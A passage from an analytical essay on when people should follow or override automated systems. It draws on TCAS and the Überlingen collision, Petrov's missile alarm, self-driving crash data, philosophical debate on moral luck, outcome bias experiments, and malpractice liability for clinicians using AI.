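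After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets international flying rules, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the American pilot's website Code7700, says that crews trained in the United States had been doing this all along. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, holds that these orders take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

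### A missile warning in 1983

The opposite lesson seems to follow from the best-known override. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*, he could either declare the alarm false or pass it to his superiors, who would decide whether to strike back. He declared it false, and no missiles came.

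Petrov had reasons for this besides a feeling. His training had led him to expect an all-out attack, so five missiles seemed far too few. The satellite system was also fairly new, and he didn't completely trust it, as recounted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. That was weak evidence at first, because the radar couldn't have detected real missiles until some minutes later.

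The four further launch warnings were not much evidence of an attack either, because a fault in the satellite system that could produce one false warning could also produce five. Petrov would have had better reason to worry if a different kind of sensor had detected even one missile.

The satellite system had no record comparable to that of an expert robot. Nobody had ever launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so nobody could have measured how often the system would detect one. Petrov was therefore not overriding a machine known to be more accurate than he was, and his success is not a counterexample to Millar and Kerr's argument. (Whether he was also lucky is a matter for the next section.)

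### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Even an excellent record would not have made the alarm trustworthy by itself. Suppose that a detector gives the right answer 99 percent of the time, both when there is an attack and when there isn't, and that an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 checks. In 10 million checks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
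| Attack | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No attack | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

The detector would raise 100,098 alarms, and only 99 of them would be real. About 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false, although the detector is right 99 percent of the time. When an event's base rate, the share of cases in which it occurs, is much lower than the detector's error rate, nearly all alarms are false.

Petrov might have had reason to think an attack was more likely than usual, because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. But even if the base rate had been a hundred times higher, at 1 in 1,000, about 91 percent of the alarms would still have been false. His point about the number of missiles would have lowered the probability of a real attack further. If a fault was, say, 50 times as likely as a real attack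 to produce a report of just five missiles, the chance that the alarm was real would have fallen from 9 percent to about 0.2 percent.

An alarm is sometimes worth obeying even when the base rate is low. Most pilots who receive a TCAS order would probably have missed the other aircraft anyway, but they should still obey, because an unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet does very little harm. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, the action threshold from the earlier discussion of values is about 1 in 10,000, and a pilot should climb whenever the chance of a collision is higher than that. Launching missiles in response to an attack that isn't happening is at least as bad as failing to answer a real one, so the chance of an attack would have to be above 50 percent to justify launching. On the figures in the table, the alarm raised that chance to only 0.1 percent.

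### When a mistake can't be undone

Anything people learn after an irreversible step comes too late to change the decision. Nobody could have recalled Soviet missiles after a launch, so if the Soviet Union had launched at once, seeing the radar screens stay empty a few minutes later would not have helped.

Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, explains that the satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide whether to react. Waiting for the radar would have used up much of that time. But it would also have made the decision far more accurate, and very little could have been worth the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The calculation that leaves the physician two minutes for a review could therefore favour waiting even when an attack may be on its way.

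Petrov was deciding whether to report the alarm, not whether to launch. His superiors could have rejected his report, so making it would not in itself have been irreversible. But it would have left the decision to people who were under great pressure and further from the evidence. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted by WGBH, said the protocols clearly required Petrov to report the alarm.

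The risk of irreversible harm isn't always a reason to override the machine. It supports the system's recommendation to admit the 68-year-old, because a fatal heart attack at home can't be undone, while a needless night in hospital does little lasting damage. For the Tupolev crew, either direction could have led to an irreversible disaster, so the danger gave them no reason to prefer the human order. Doing nothing isn't automatically safe either, because two aircraft converging at the same height will collide if both stay level.

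### What the crash records show

Driverless cars now have the kind of safety record that Millar and Kerr could only imagine for Google's car in 2012. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

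The company calculated these figures itself, using crash reports that the law requires and the public can inspect. It adjusted the human figures because its cars drive more in some parts of a city than in others, and because people don't report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. It made the second adjustment when comparing all injury crashes, but not when comparing serious ones.

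Independent researchers found a similar advantage over fewer miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report. The second figure varied from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the cars did slightly worse than human drivers, but the sample there was small.

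The human average in these comparisons includes drivers who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones, so a sober, attentive passenger probably drives better than average. But to match Waymo's record, she would need to have less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes. Crash rates also don't show how often she would be right when she disagrees with the car. And Waymo's record doesn't cover every car that steers itself. The human figures it is compared with leave out freeways, and the Institute could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because they don't publish how far their cars drive.

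### Taking over in the last seconds

A good driver may still be bad at taking over suddenly. In October 2018, a Waymo test car was travelling at about 21 mph in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began moving into its lane. The test driver took control and steered right, into the path of a motorcyclist who had just moved out to overtake at about 28 mph, according to Waymo's collision report (2018). The motorcyclist was injured. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a simulation in which the system, which had been tracking the motorcycle, avoided both vehicles by slowing down and moving slightly within its lane.

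A company's simulation of its own system is weaker evidence than a crash record. Still, the accident shows how much a driver has to know before he replaces the system's manoeuvre with his own. He needed to know what was behind him to change lanes safely, and he had no time to look.

Counts of similar crashes give this some support. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted American crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 by who was driving. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the automated vehicle struck the other in 8 of the 24 crashes where a safety driver had deliberately switched the system off, but in only 1 of the 30 where a safety driver was present and the system was still driving. The numbers are small, and safety drivers tend to step in when a situation is already dangerous, so the takeovers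 may not have caused the difference.

People also need time to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews research on drivers whose cars prompt them to take over. In one analysis of 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to make their first deliberate movement, and the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.72 seconds. Drivers given little time tended to act quickly and badly. Most of them didn't have to decide whether the car was wrong, because it had already prompted them to take over.

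Everyday driving provides evidence about takeovers that drivers make without being asked. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers in cars with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. In 2,031 of them, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For these cases, Wang and Zhou estimated how soon the two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of them, the shortest estimated time was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

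These figures don't prove that the drivers made things worse. The gap was already closing, brakes take time to work, and nobody knows what the system would have done. Drivers were also more likely to take over when their car was closing in faster than a model of human driving predicted, so they may often have had good reason. But someone who takes over should expect the danger to increase before it decreases, and leave enough time for that.

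Many drivers intervene too late or not at all. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, covers crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In more than half of the 109 crashes where it could measure visibility, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA also found 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident while the car kept controlling its speed.

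These cases all come from crashes, so they leave out drivers who took over successfully. People who drive cars remotely are hard to judge for the same reason. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports three crashes, at 2, 8 and 9 mph, in which a remote operator took control of a Tesla that needed help and hit something. Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators intervene, so outsiders can't tell whether three is a lot. The low speeds suggest that extra time doesn't fully make up for seeing the road through a camera.

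### A default and a short list of exceptions

Someone with only seconds to act can't work out base rates or how much harm a delay would do. An airline, a hospital or a regulator can do this months earlier, using records of what happened when people and the machine disagreed. They should therefore decide in advance whether people should follow the machine by default, and add a short list of exceptions.

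A good exception has to be recognisable in the time available and reliable in the conditions where people will use it. Seeing the other aircraft may be a reasonable exception by day, but it is unreliable at night. "If you are sure that the machine is wrong" is a bad exception under any conditions, because people often feel sure when the machine is right. The exception should also specify what to do, so that nobody has to invent a manoeuvre on the spot, and it has to be safe for anyone else who is following the machine's instructions.

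If someone can write an exception down beforehand, engineers can often build it into the machine instead of leaving it to people. TCAS, for example, stops issuing orders to climb or descend when an aircraft is below roughly 1,000 feet, because a manoeuvre that low could be dangerous. The list of exceptions for people should contain what the machine can't detect or what engineers haven't yet built in.

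A more serious objection is that the most important exceptions may be ones nobody thought of. The broken leg was a good reason to reject the formula because it was so rare. Any short list of exceptions will sometimes require a person to follow the machine even when she has noticed a decisive reason not to. A general exception for plain malfunctions, such as a display that shows another patient's name, would cover some of these cases. The people who write the list have to accept some remaining mistakes to prevent a larger number of bad overrides.

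Under the rule, the crew at Überlingen would have followed TCAS and climbed. The exceptions include an alarm that the aircraft is about to hit the ground or lose lift, but not a controller's order. The instructor would have had nothing to discuss when the copilot said "It says 'climb'". Nobody needed to know that the Boeing was descending, but both crews had to have learned the same rule, so it had to be international.

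In Petrov's case the default has to be different, because the system had no established record and a mistaken launch could not be undone. A sensible default would be to treat an alarm from the satellites alone as unconfirmed unless a different kind of sensor also detected missiles. Petrov could then have reported the alarm as unconfirmed, instead of having to call it either an attack or a false alarm. This default would have protected the country even if the officer on duty had been more obedient.

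Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm, that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, would not make a good standing rule for overriding the warning system. If the Soviet Union had made a policy of ignoring small attacks, an enemy who learned of it could have begun with five missiles. Requiring confirmation from another sensor is harder to exploit, although it would leave leaders less time to respond to a real attack.

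Cars need two defaults. A passenger in a driverless car with a record like Waymo's should normally let the car drive, even if it brakes later than she would. She might press the stop button if there is smoke in the car, or if the car is about to drive into floodwater it doesn't seem to have detected. She shouldn't press it just because another car has cut in, since the system has dealt with that many times and a sudden stop could cause a crash.

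The test driver in 2018 was in a different position. Waymo employed him to intervene because its system did not yet have its present record, so it was reasonable for him to act when he thought a collision was coming. The rule would have helped him because he would have known in advance to brake and stay in his lane unless he had already checked the next one. The system did something close to this in the simulation.

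A driver using driver assistance such as Autopilot should by default brake as soon as she sees a hazard the car isn't responding to. These systems have no safety record like Waymo's that would justify deferring to them, and she remains responsible for the driving. If she waits to see whether the car will brake by itself, she may run out of time to stop it.

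## Judging an override after the outcome is known

Suppose the physician sent the 68-year-old home against the system's advice, and the hospital reviews her decision a week later. The review may take five minutes if he is well, but it will take much longer if he died on the first night, even though the reviewers will have the same notes, recommendation and reasons in either case. Philosophers disagree about whether the outcome should change the verdict.

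### The exchange between Williams and Nagel

Williams and Nagel started the modern debate about moral luck with two papers in 1976. Both were responding to Kant's view that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing. That view rests on the control principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, this principle holds that we can assess people morally only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control.

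In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) argues that this principle is hard to reject and just as hard to live by. A lorry driver who hasn't had his brakes checked recently is slightly careless. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for her death. If no child appears, he has little to blame himself for, although he was equally careless and had no control over whether one would.

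Nagel finds the same pattern in decisions under uncertainty. In 1825 the Decembrists, Russian officers, persuaded their troops to revolt against the tsar. They would have been heroes if they had won. They lost, and bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the soldiers who had followed them. Nagel writes of a person who makes such a decision that "how things turn out determines what he has done". He adds that some acts are so bad or so risky that no result could make them right.

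He distinguishes four kinds of luck, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual names. All four could affect the physician:

- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, such as whether the patient has a heart attack that night.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. A colleague who would have made the same decision may have had the night off.
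- Constitutive luck is luck in one's temperament and abilities. The physician may be overconfident by nature.
- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does, which is the old problem of free will.

Nagel argues that if we discount everything luck has influenced, we can praise or blame people for hardly anything. He doesn't think the problem has a solution. The hospital's reviewers mainly have to worry about resultant luck, because it accounts for the difference between the short meeting and the long one.

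Williams's paper, which The Information Philosopher reproduces in a later version, is about a painter loosely based on Gauguin. He cares about his family but leaves them to paint, without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams claims that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". No rule could have justified it in advance, because a rule that excused great artists would be no use to someone who doesn't yet know whether he is one, and a rule that excused people convinced of their own greatness would reward self-delusion.

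If Gauguin reaches Tahiti and paints badly, his project itself has failed, and he was wrong to go. If he injures himself on the way and never paints again, he also has no justification, but nobody has learned that he was wrong.

Williams also discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any spectator, even one sitting beside him in the cab. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret, the regret a person has about something because he was the one who did it. Other people will rightly tell the driver it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed too quickly.

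Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, points out that Nagel and Williams were asking different questions. Nagel asks how much blame someone deserves, and luck makes the drivers in his example only more or less blameworthy. Williams asks whether success can put someone partly beyond ordinary moral criticism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams concludes that either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck or it isn't the supreme kind of value.

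### Three replies

One reply, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call an epistemic argument, is that luck changes only what we know about a person's fault. A drunk driver who kills someone has shown how dangerous his driving was, whereas we may know very little about a drunk driver who got home safely. This would justify treating the two differently only while we knew less about the second. If reviewers can see from the physician's notes exactly what she knew, they learn little more from the patient's death about how careful she was.

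The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much a person is responsible for from how blameworthy she is. If two drivers are equally careless and only one of them kills a child, that driver is responsible for a death but is no more blameworthy than the other. Likewise, a physician whose patient died is responsible for the death, but her decision was no worse than if the patient had lived.

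Susan Wolf agrees that the two drivers are equally at fault, but thinks the one who killed a child ought to feel worse and take more responsibility for what happened. In her view, accepting the consequences of one's actions without working out exactly how much of them was one's fault is a virtue we have no name for. A physician with this virtue would visit the patient's family even if she had made a good decision, and her colleagues shouldn't treat her distress as an admission of fault.

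Wolf's position suits a hospital well, because it lets the reviewers respond differently to the two cases while judging the decision the same way in both. They owe an explanation to the family of the patient who died, but not to the patient who survived. Nagel could reply that this still leaves out the fact that one physician sent home a man who then died. But the reviewers can acknowledge that fact without pretending that she should have foreseen his death.

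### Justification and result

To see how often a decision and its result come apart, imagine 100 overrides at the hospital. In 20 of them, the physician had a reason as good as the wrong name on the blood sample, which in the earlier example gave her an 82 percent chance of being right. In the other 80 she only felt certain, which gave her a 34 percent chance. Suppose also that wrongly admitting a patient is as bad as wrongly discharging one, so that an override is justified if it is more likely than not to be right. The overrides would then divide roughly as follows:

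| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Justified at the time | 16 | 4 |
| Not justified at the time | 27 | 53 |

Of the 43 overrides that turned out well, 27 were bad decisions. A hospital that praised every successful override would therefore mostly be praising people for taking risks they shouldn't have taken. If it also punished every failure, it would punish four physicians for decisions it should want them to repeat. (Petrov's override of the missile warning was both justified and successful, though it was luck that he was the officer on duty.)

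The table also helps explain what Millar and Kerr mean when they call successful overrides "moral luck", a term for which they cite both Nagel and Williams. They claim both that the physician had no adequate justification for overriding the machine and that the good result was due to chance, and either claim can be true without the other.

A gifted physician who has never kept a record of her results succeeds because of her skill, but she has no adequate reason to rely on it. The better-performing bail judges were in the same position before anyone had measured their performance. Conversely, a physician may find the wrong name on a sample and order a new test, which comes back normal only because the laboratory has mixed up the samples again. If the patient happens to be healthy, the physician's decision was justified but succeeded by luck.

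Millar and Kerr's argument depends mainly on the claim about justification, and "moral luck" is an odd name for that claim. In Nagel's sense, moral luck exists only if people continue to judge someone morally for things she didn't control. The reviewers would be doing this if they gave the physician real moral credit because the patient lived. Millar and Kerr think the reviewers shouldn't, so their view on this point is closer to Kant's than to Williams's.

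### Whether success can justify an override afterwards

Williams's own paper contains several reasons to doubt that success can justify a physician who had no good reason to override the machine, even if it can justify Gauguin.

He says that a trustee may not gamble with money that belongs to children, even if all the winnings would go to them, and that winning would not weaken the objection at all. The physician is in much the same position. She is risking the patient's life, not her own, so his survival doesn't make the risk permissible in retrospect.

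Williams also distinguishes Gauguin's choice from decisions people make repeatedly. In repeated decisions, he thinks, people rightly care more about whether they reasoned well than about how one case turned out, and someone who reasoned badly expresses her regret by resolving to do better next time. Gauguin's success gives his whole later life its meaning, and he looks back on his choice from within that life. An emergency physician's decision to send one man home with indigestion belongs with the repeated decisions, because she decides whether to admit patients every day and no one's later life gets its meaning from that one case.

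Even if Gauguin succeeds, he can't give his family a justification they have to accept. Lang asks what use his justification is if they can still complain. A physician has to answer to the patient and the hospital, so she needs a justification she can give them.

Nagel objects to Williams in a footnote. He argues that if success could morally justify Gauguin, then Gauguin could have said beforehand that he would be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he didn't. The physician could similarly say, "If I send him home and he lives, I will have been right." But she could say the same about admitting him, so this reasoning doesn't help her choose.

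On most evidence-based accounts, success does not justify an override, because evidence-based practice is supposed to help people decide, and they must decide before they know the result. Millar and Kerr similarly write that an occasional success "does not provide any systematic criterion for generating the best outcomes".

The gifted physician may have known all along that the patient was well, even if she couldn't have proved it. Williams allows for this kind of case, but says that being right was still luck, given what the person had to go on at the time. So her gift may change what we think of her as a diagnostician, but it doesn't give her a justification she could have used that night.

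Patients have a better claim to Gauguin's kind of justification than physicians do. Suppose a violinist refuses the operation that a system ranks first, because it could numb her left hand. If she plays for ten more years, she may later think those years made the risk worthwhile. She risked her own life for something central to it, whereas a physician would be risking a life that a patient had entrusted to them.

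### When deference ends badly

Someone who follows the machine is also exposed to luck. In the nine-against-seven example, a physician who always defers will make the wrong decision in about 21 of every 100 disagreements, and in each of those cases her own opinion was right.

Suppose the system recommends sending a patient home and the physician, who would have admitted him, defers. The same two distinctions apply:

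| | The patient is well | The patient has a heart attack at home |
|---|---|---|
| She had no good evidence against the system | Justified, and it worked | Justified, with bad luck |
| She had seen another patient's name on the blood sample | Unjustified, with good luck | Unjustified, and it failed |

If the physician's justified deference leads to a bad outcome, the machine's record is a good defence of her decision, but it does not remove her agent-regret. Like the lorry driver, she did nothing wrong, but she was involved because she signed the discharge. Williams suggests testing whether someone sees such an event as only distantly her concern by asking whether an insurance payment to the victim would settle her unease. We would think less of a physician who felt that it did.

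A doctor who regrets deferring to the algorithm may wrongly conclude that she should trust herself next time. She can wish she had admitted this patient and still think she decided correctly. If so, she should decide the same way in the next such case. Otherwise she may make several bad overrides because deferring turned out badly once.

A decision that goes wrong should therefore be judged by whether it was justified or careless, regardless of whether the person followed the algorithm or overrode it. A physician who ignored the wrong name because "the computer said so" can't use the system's track record as an excuse, since that record was a reason to trust it only when it had the right patient's blood. A jury may apply a different standard.

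### Handing tragic choices to a machine

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that machines could sometimes relieve people of this burden. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no one can rightly be held responsible for it. Danaher thinks some of these gaps are welcome, though most writers want to close them. His reason is that some choices are tragic, in that two moral obligations conflict and a person can meet one only by failing to meet the other. His example is a physician who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both.

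Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that nothing tragic is involved, they can accept responsibility and live with the guilt, or they can get someone else to decide. Delegation often works well, as when two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly ask an arbitrator. But delegating to another person also moves the distress to that person. This happens to content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material so that other social media users don't have to. Danaher assumes that a machine doesn't suffer, so delegating to it would cause less distress.

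Danaher warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves. He also limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable. These limits exclude most disagreements in an emergency department. The 68-year-old either has a serious heart condition or doesn't, and admitting him doesn't break an obligation to anyone else. His case would become a tragic choice if he and another patient both needed the last monitored bed.

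The main objection comes from Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for the outcome. If a hospital's managers would be responsible for dividing a budget badly, they are still responsible if they let a machine divide it badly. Danaher replies that choosing a good arbitrator is a different act from making the arbitrator's decision, and can be blameless even if the decision is not. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice.

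That last reply weakens the case for using a machine. If a physician deserves no blame when she chooses between two dying patients as well as anyone could, then letting a machine choose does not reduce her blame. Delegating might still spare her some distress, but much of that relief is lost if she can override the machine, because she must then decide whether to let its choice stand. Danaher's proposal also conflicts with Chang's, described earlier, which would have machines call in a human when they detect a hard choice.

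### How results distort judgment

People find it hard to separate a decision from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this in five experiments. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate.

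The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. In 44 percent of all the pairs of cases that differed only in the result, they rated the successful version higher, and in 9 percent they rated the unsuccessful version higher. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the result ought to matter. Seven said no, but those seven had also rated the successful decisions higher.

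Baron and Hershey also used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, because the students might have thought the physician knew something they didn't. On a scale from −30 to 30, choosing an 80 percent chance of $300 over a certain $200 scored 7.5 if the person won and −6.5 if he lost. People who took the $200 also got a higher rating if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won.

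In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing which of two decks to draw a card from, and that a red card would win them both $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew what was in the other. In one version, the classmate first chose the unknown deck and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, so the classmate who lost had made the better decision. Yet 12 of the 29 students whose classmate lost became less willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and only 3 became more willing. When the classmate won, 13 of 29 students became more willing and 1 became less willing.

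Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each of them read only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure:

| Who decided to operate | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

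The effect was larger than in the original experiment, but the two designs differ, so the sizes are hard to compare. People also judged a failure more harshly when the physician had made the decision than when the patient had. If this applies to overrides, a physician whose override fails will be criticized more than a patient who rejected the same advice with the same result.

Most people in the replication said that the result should count, while few in the original study had. Only 44 said that it probably or definitely shouldn't, and even they rated successful decisions higher. Some of the others may have taken a "good decision" to mean one that works out well. Every group in the replication learned the result, so the study can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. Neither study involved a machine.

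Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes relevant. If reviewers don't know what a physician knew, a bad result is some evidence that she missed something. Results can also show how likely something is, as when drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gives some idea of what is in it, but this takes many draws. Reviewers make a mistake when they already know everything the physician knew and still let the result of one decision change their opinion of it.

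### Telling skill from luck

Many results together can show what one result can't. In the nine-against-seven example, a physician who overrode the machine in randomly chosen disagreements would be right about 21 percent of the time. A single success is therefore weak evidence of skill, because one blind override in five succeeds. The next table compares her with two physicians who choose their overrides better. It assumes that each makes ten overrides, and that the result of one doesn't affect the others:

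| Correct overrides out of ten | Right 21% of the time (overriding blindly) | Right 50% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |
| At least 3 | 35% | 95% | 99% |
| At least 5 | 4% | 62% | 83% |
| At least 7 | 0.1% | 17% | 38% |

Almost anyone who overrides a machine ten times will be right at least once, and even three successes would be unremarkable. Someone overriding blindly would get five or more only about 4 percent of the time, so a physician who gets that many probably has some ability to tell when the machine is wrong.

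That ability may still not be enough, because she has to be right in more than half of her overrides to be more accurate than the machine. As the table shows, ten overrides are too few to reliably distinguish a physician who is right half the time from one who is right 60 percent of the time. That takes about 200, as calculated earlier.

The 4 percent is also misleading if the hospital picks out its best overrider after seeing the results. Among 50 physicians who all override blindly, about two will get five or more right out of ten. They and their colleagues may sincerely believe they have a gift. To find out whether they do, the hospital should ignore the ten results that made them stand out and count their next ones.

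### Writing the reason down first

This counting doesn't work if people remember their successful overrides better than the others. Reviewers also can't judge what a physician knew at the time if they have to rely on what she says after the patient has died, because she may honestly remember more doubt, or better reasons, than she had. Recording the decision and the reason for it before anyone knows the result remedies both problems.

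The record can be short:

- what the machine recommended, which version it was and what the person did instead
- the reason, in enough detail for a colleague to check it
- how likely the person thinks it is that she is right
- whether she disagrees with the machine's prediction or with the value it gives to each kind of mistake
- what result, by what date, would show that she was wrong

In an emergency she can add the reason afterwards, as long as the result is still unknown. "Sample labelled with another patient's name" takes a few seconds to type. If her only reason is "doesn't look cardiac to me", writing it down may make her reconsider.

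The hospital's reviewers should first read the record without knowing what happened to the patient, and decide whether the reason for the override was good enough. This follows Baron and Hershey's advice to re-examine a decision from the position of the person who made it. Some evidence suggests this would help. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias after the researchers drew their attention to what the decision-maker intended. The reviewers should learn the outcome only after they have judged the reason, because they need it to decide what the hospital owes the patient.

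The hospital can also group the records by type of reason instead of by physician. If 50 physicians each override the system once a week, it will have 200 cases within a month, far sooner than any one physician would. The hospital might discover that physicians are usually right when they override because they think a sample was mislabelled, and usually wrong when they override because the patient looks healthy. A newly qualified physician could use that finding on her first night, before she has a record of her own.

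People may learn to write the reasons reviewers like. A physician who just feels certain could search the file for a respectable detail to cite. Grouping results by type of reason offers some protection, because if people use one type as a cover, its success rate will fall. But the lower rate also makes honest uses of that reason look worse, so someone still has to read individual records.

The hospital should ask for the same record when a physician disagrees with the machine and defers. If only those who override have to explain themselves, deferring becomes the easy way to avoid trouble, even for a physician who has seen the wrong name. The hospital would also have no record of the cases in which a physician was right to disagree but deferred.

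## Legal liability for overriding and for deferring

A hospital's reviewers can judge a physician's reasons before they learn what happened to the patient. Jurors can't, because hardly anyone sues over a patient who went home and recovered. The 68-year-old's case would reach a court only if he had come to harm, and the jurors would know that from the start. (A bail judge has less to fear, since American judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings.)

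### The standard of care

To win, his family would have to prove negligence, which means showing that the physician owed him a duty, that she fell below the standard of care, and that this caused his injury. The standard of care is the skill and care that a reasonably competent physician would have shown in the same circumstances. Competent physicians sometimes miss a heart attack, so a family can lose the case even when the diagnosis was plainly wrong.

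Courts have usually judged what a competent physician would do by what physicians actually do. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, provided their view is logically defensible. Courts in many American states now ask what was reasonable instead of what was customary, but they still rely heavily on expert testimony about ordinary practice.

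Following industry custom is not always a defence. In 1928, two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed the storm warnings. A federal appeals court held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful new device. A patient's family could make the same argument about physicians who ignored a better diagnostic system.

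An early legal analysis, reported in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, worked through eight situations that medical AI could create. It concluded that physicians would face liability only if they departed from the standard of care. If custom sets that standard, the cases in which a patient comes to harm work out like this:

| The machine's advice | What the physician did | Liable? |
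|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment, wrong for this patient | Followed it | No |
| Unusual treatment, wrong for this patient | Followed it | Yes |
| Usual treatment, right for this patient | Gave something unusual instead | Yes |
| Unusual treatment, right for this patient | Gave the usual treatment instead | No |

None of these answers depends on how accurate the machine is. A physician who keeps to the usual treatment is safe from liability even if she ignored a system that is right nine times out of ten. Millar and Kerr think she should follow the evidence about who decides better, but a legal standard based on custom gives her a reason to ignore it. Richard Anderson, who runs a large American malpractice insurer, warns in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that physicians can put themselves at legal risk by following AI when it departs from the current standard.

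The standard of care may come to include AI (Medical Economics, *The new malpractice frontier*, 2025). Once most emergency physicians consult such a system and normally follow it, a physician who rejects its advice will be the one departing from custom.

Whichever standard applies, it is easier to prove a claim against a physician who overrode a correct recommendation than against one who followed a wrong one. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from an insurer of nurses, notes that when nobody can see how a model works, it is hard to prove that a clinician was unreasonable to accept or reject its output. A family suing over deference would have to show that a competent physician would have spotted the model's mistake. If the physician instead rejected a correct recommendation, the patient's file already contains the advice that might have saved the patient.

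### What mock jurors decided

Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits over AI, so most of the evidence about juries comes from experiments. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports one in which 72.9 percent of mock jurors sided with the patient when an AI system had flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had seen none. In a case of missed lung cancer, 78.7 percent did.

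In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, people eligible for jury duty read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a CT scan. The abnormality was either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or cancer, from which the patient died. Participants sided with the patient more often when AI had found the abnormality than when it had missed it too. Fewer of them ruled against the radiologist if they also learned how often the AI was wrong. Bernstein says in Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved.

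The two percentages include people who would have blamed the radiologist anyway, so they don't measure how much blame the AI's disagreement added. The participants also read a short summary and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another.

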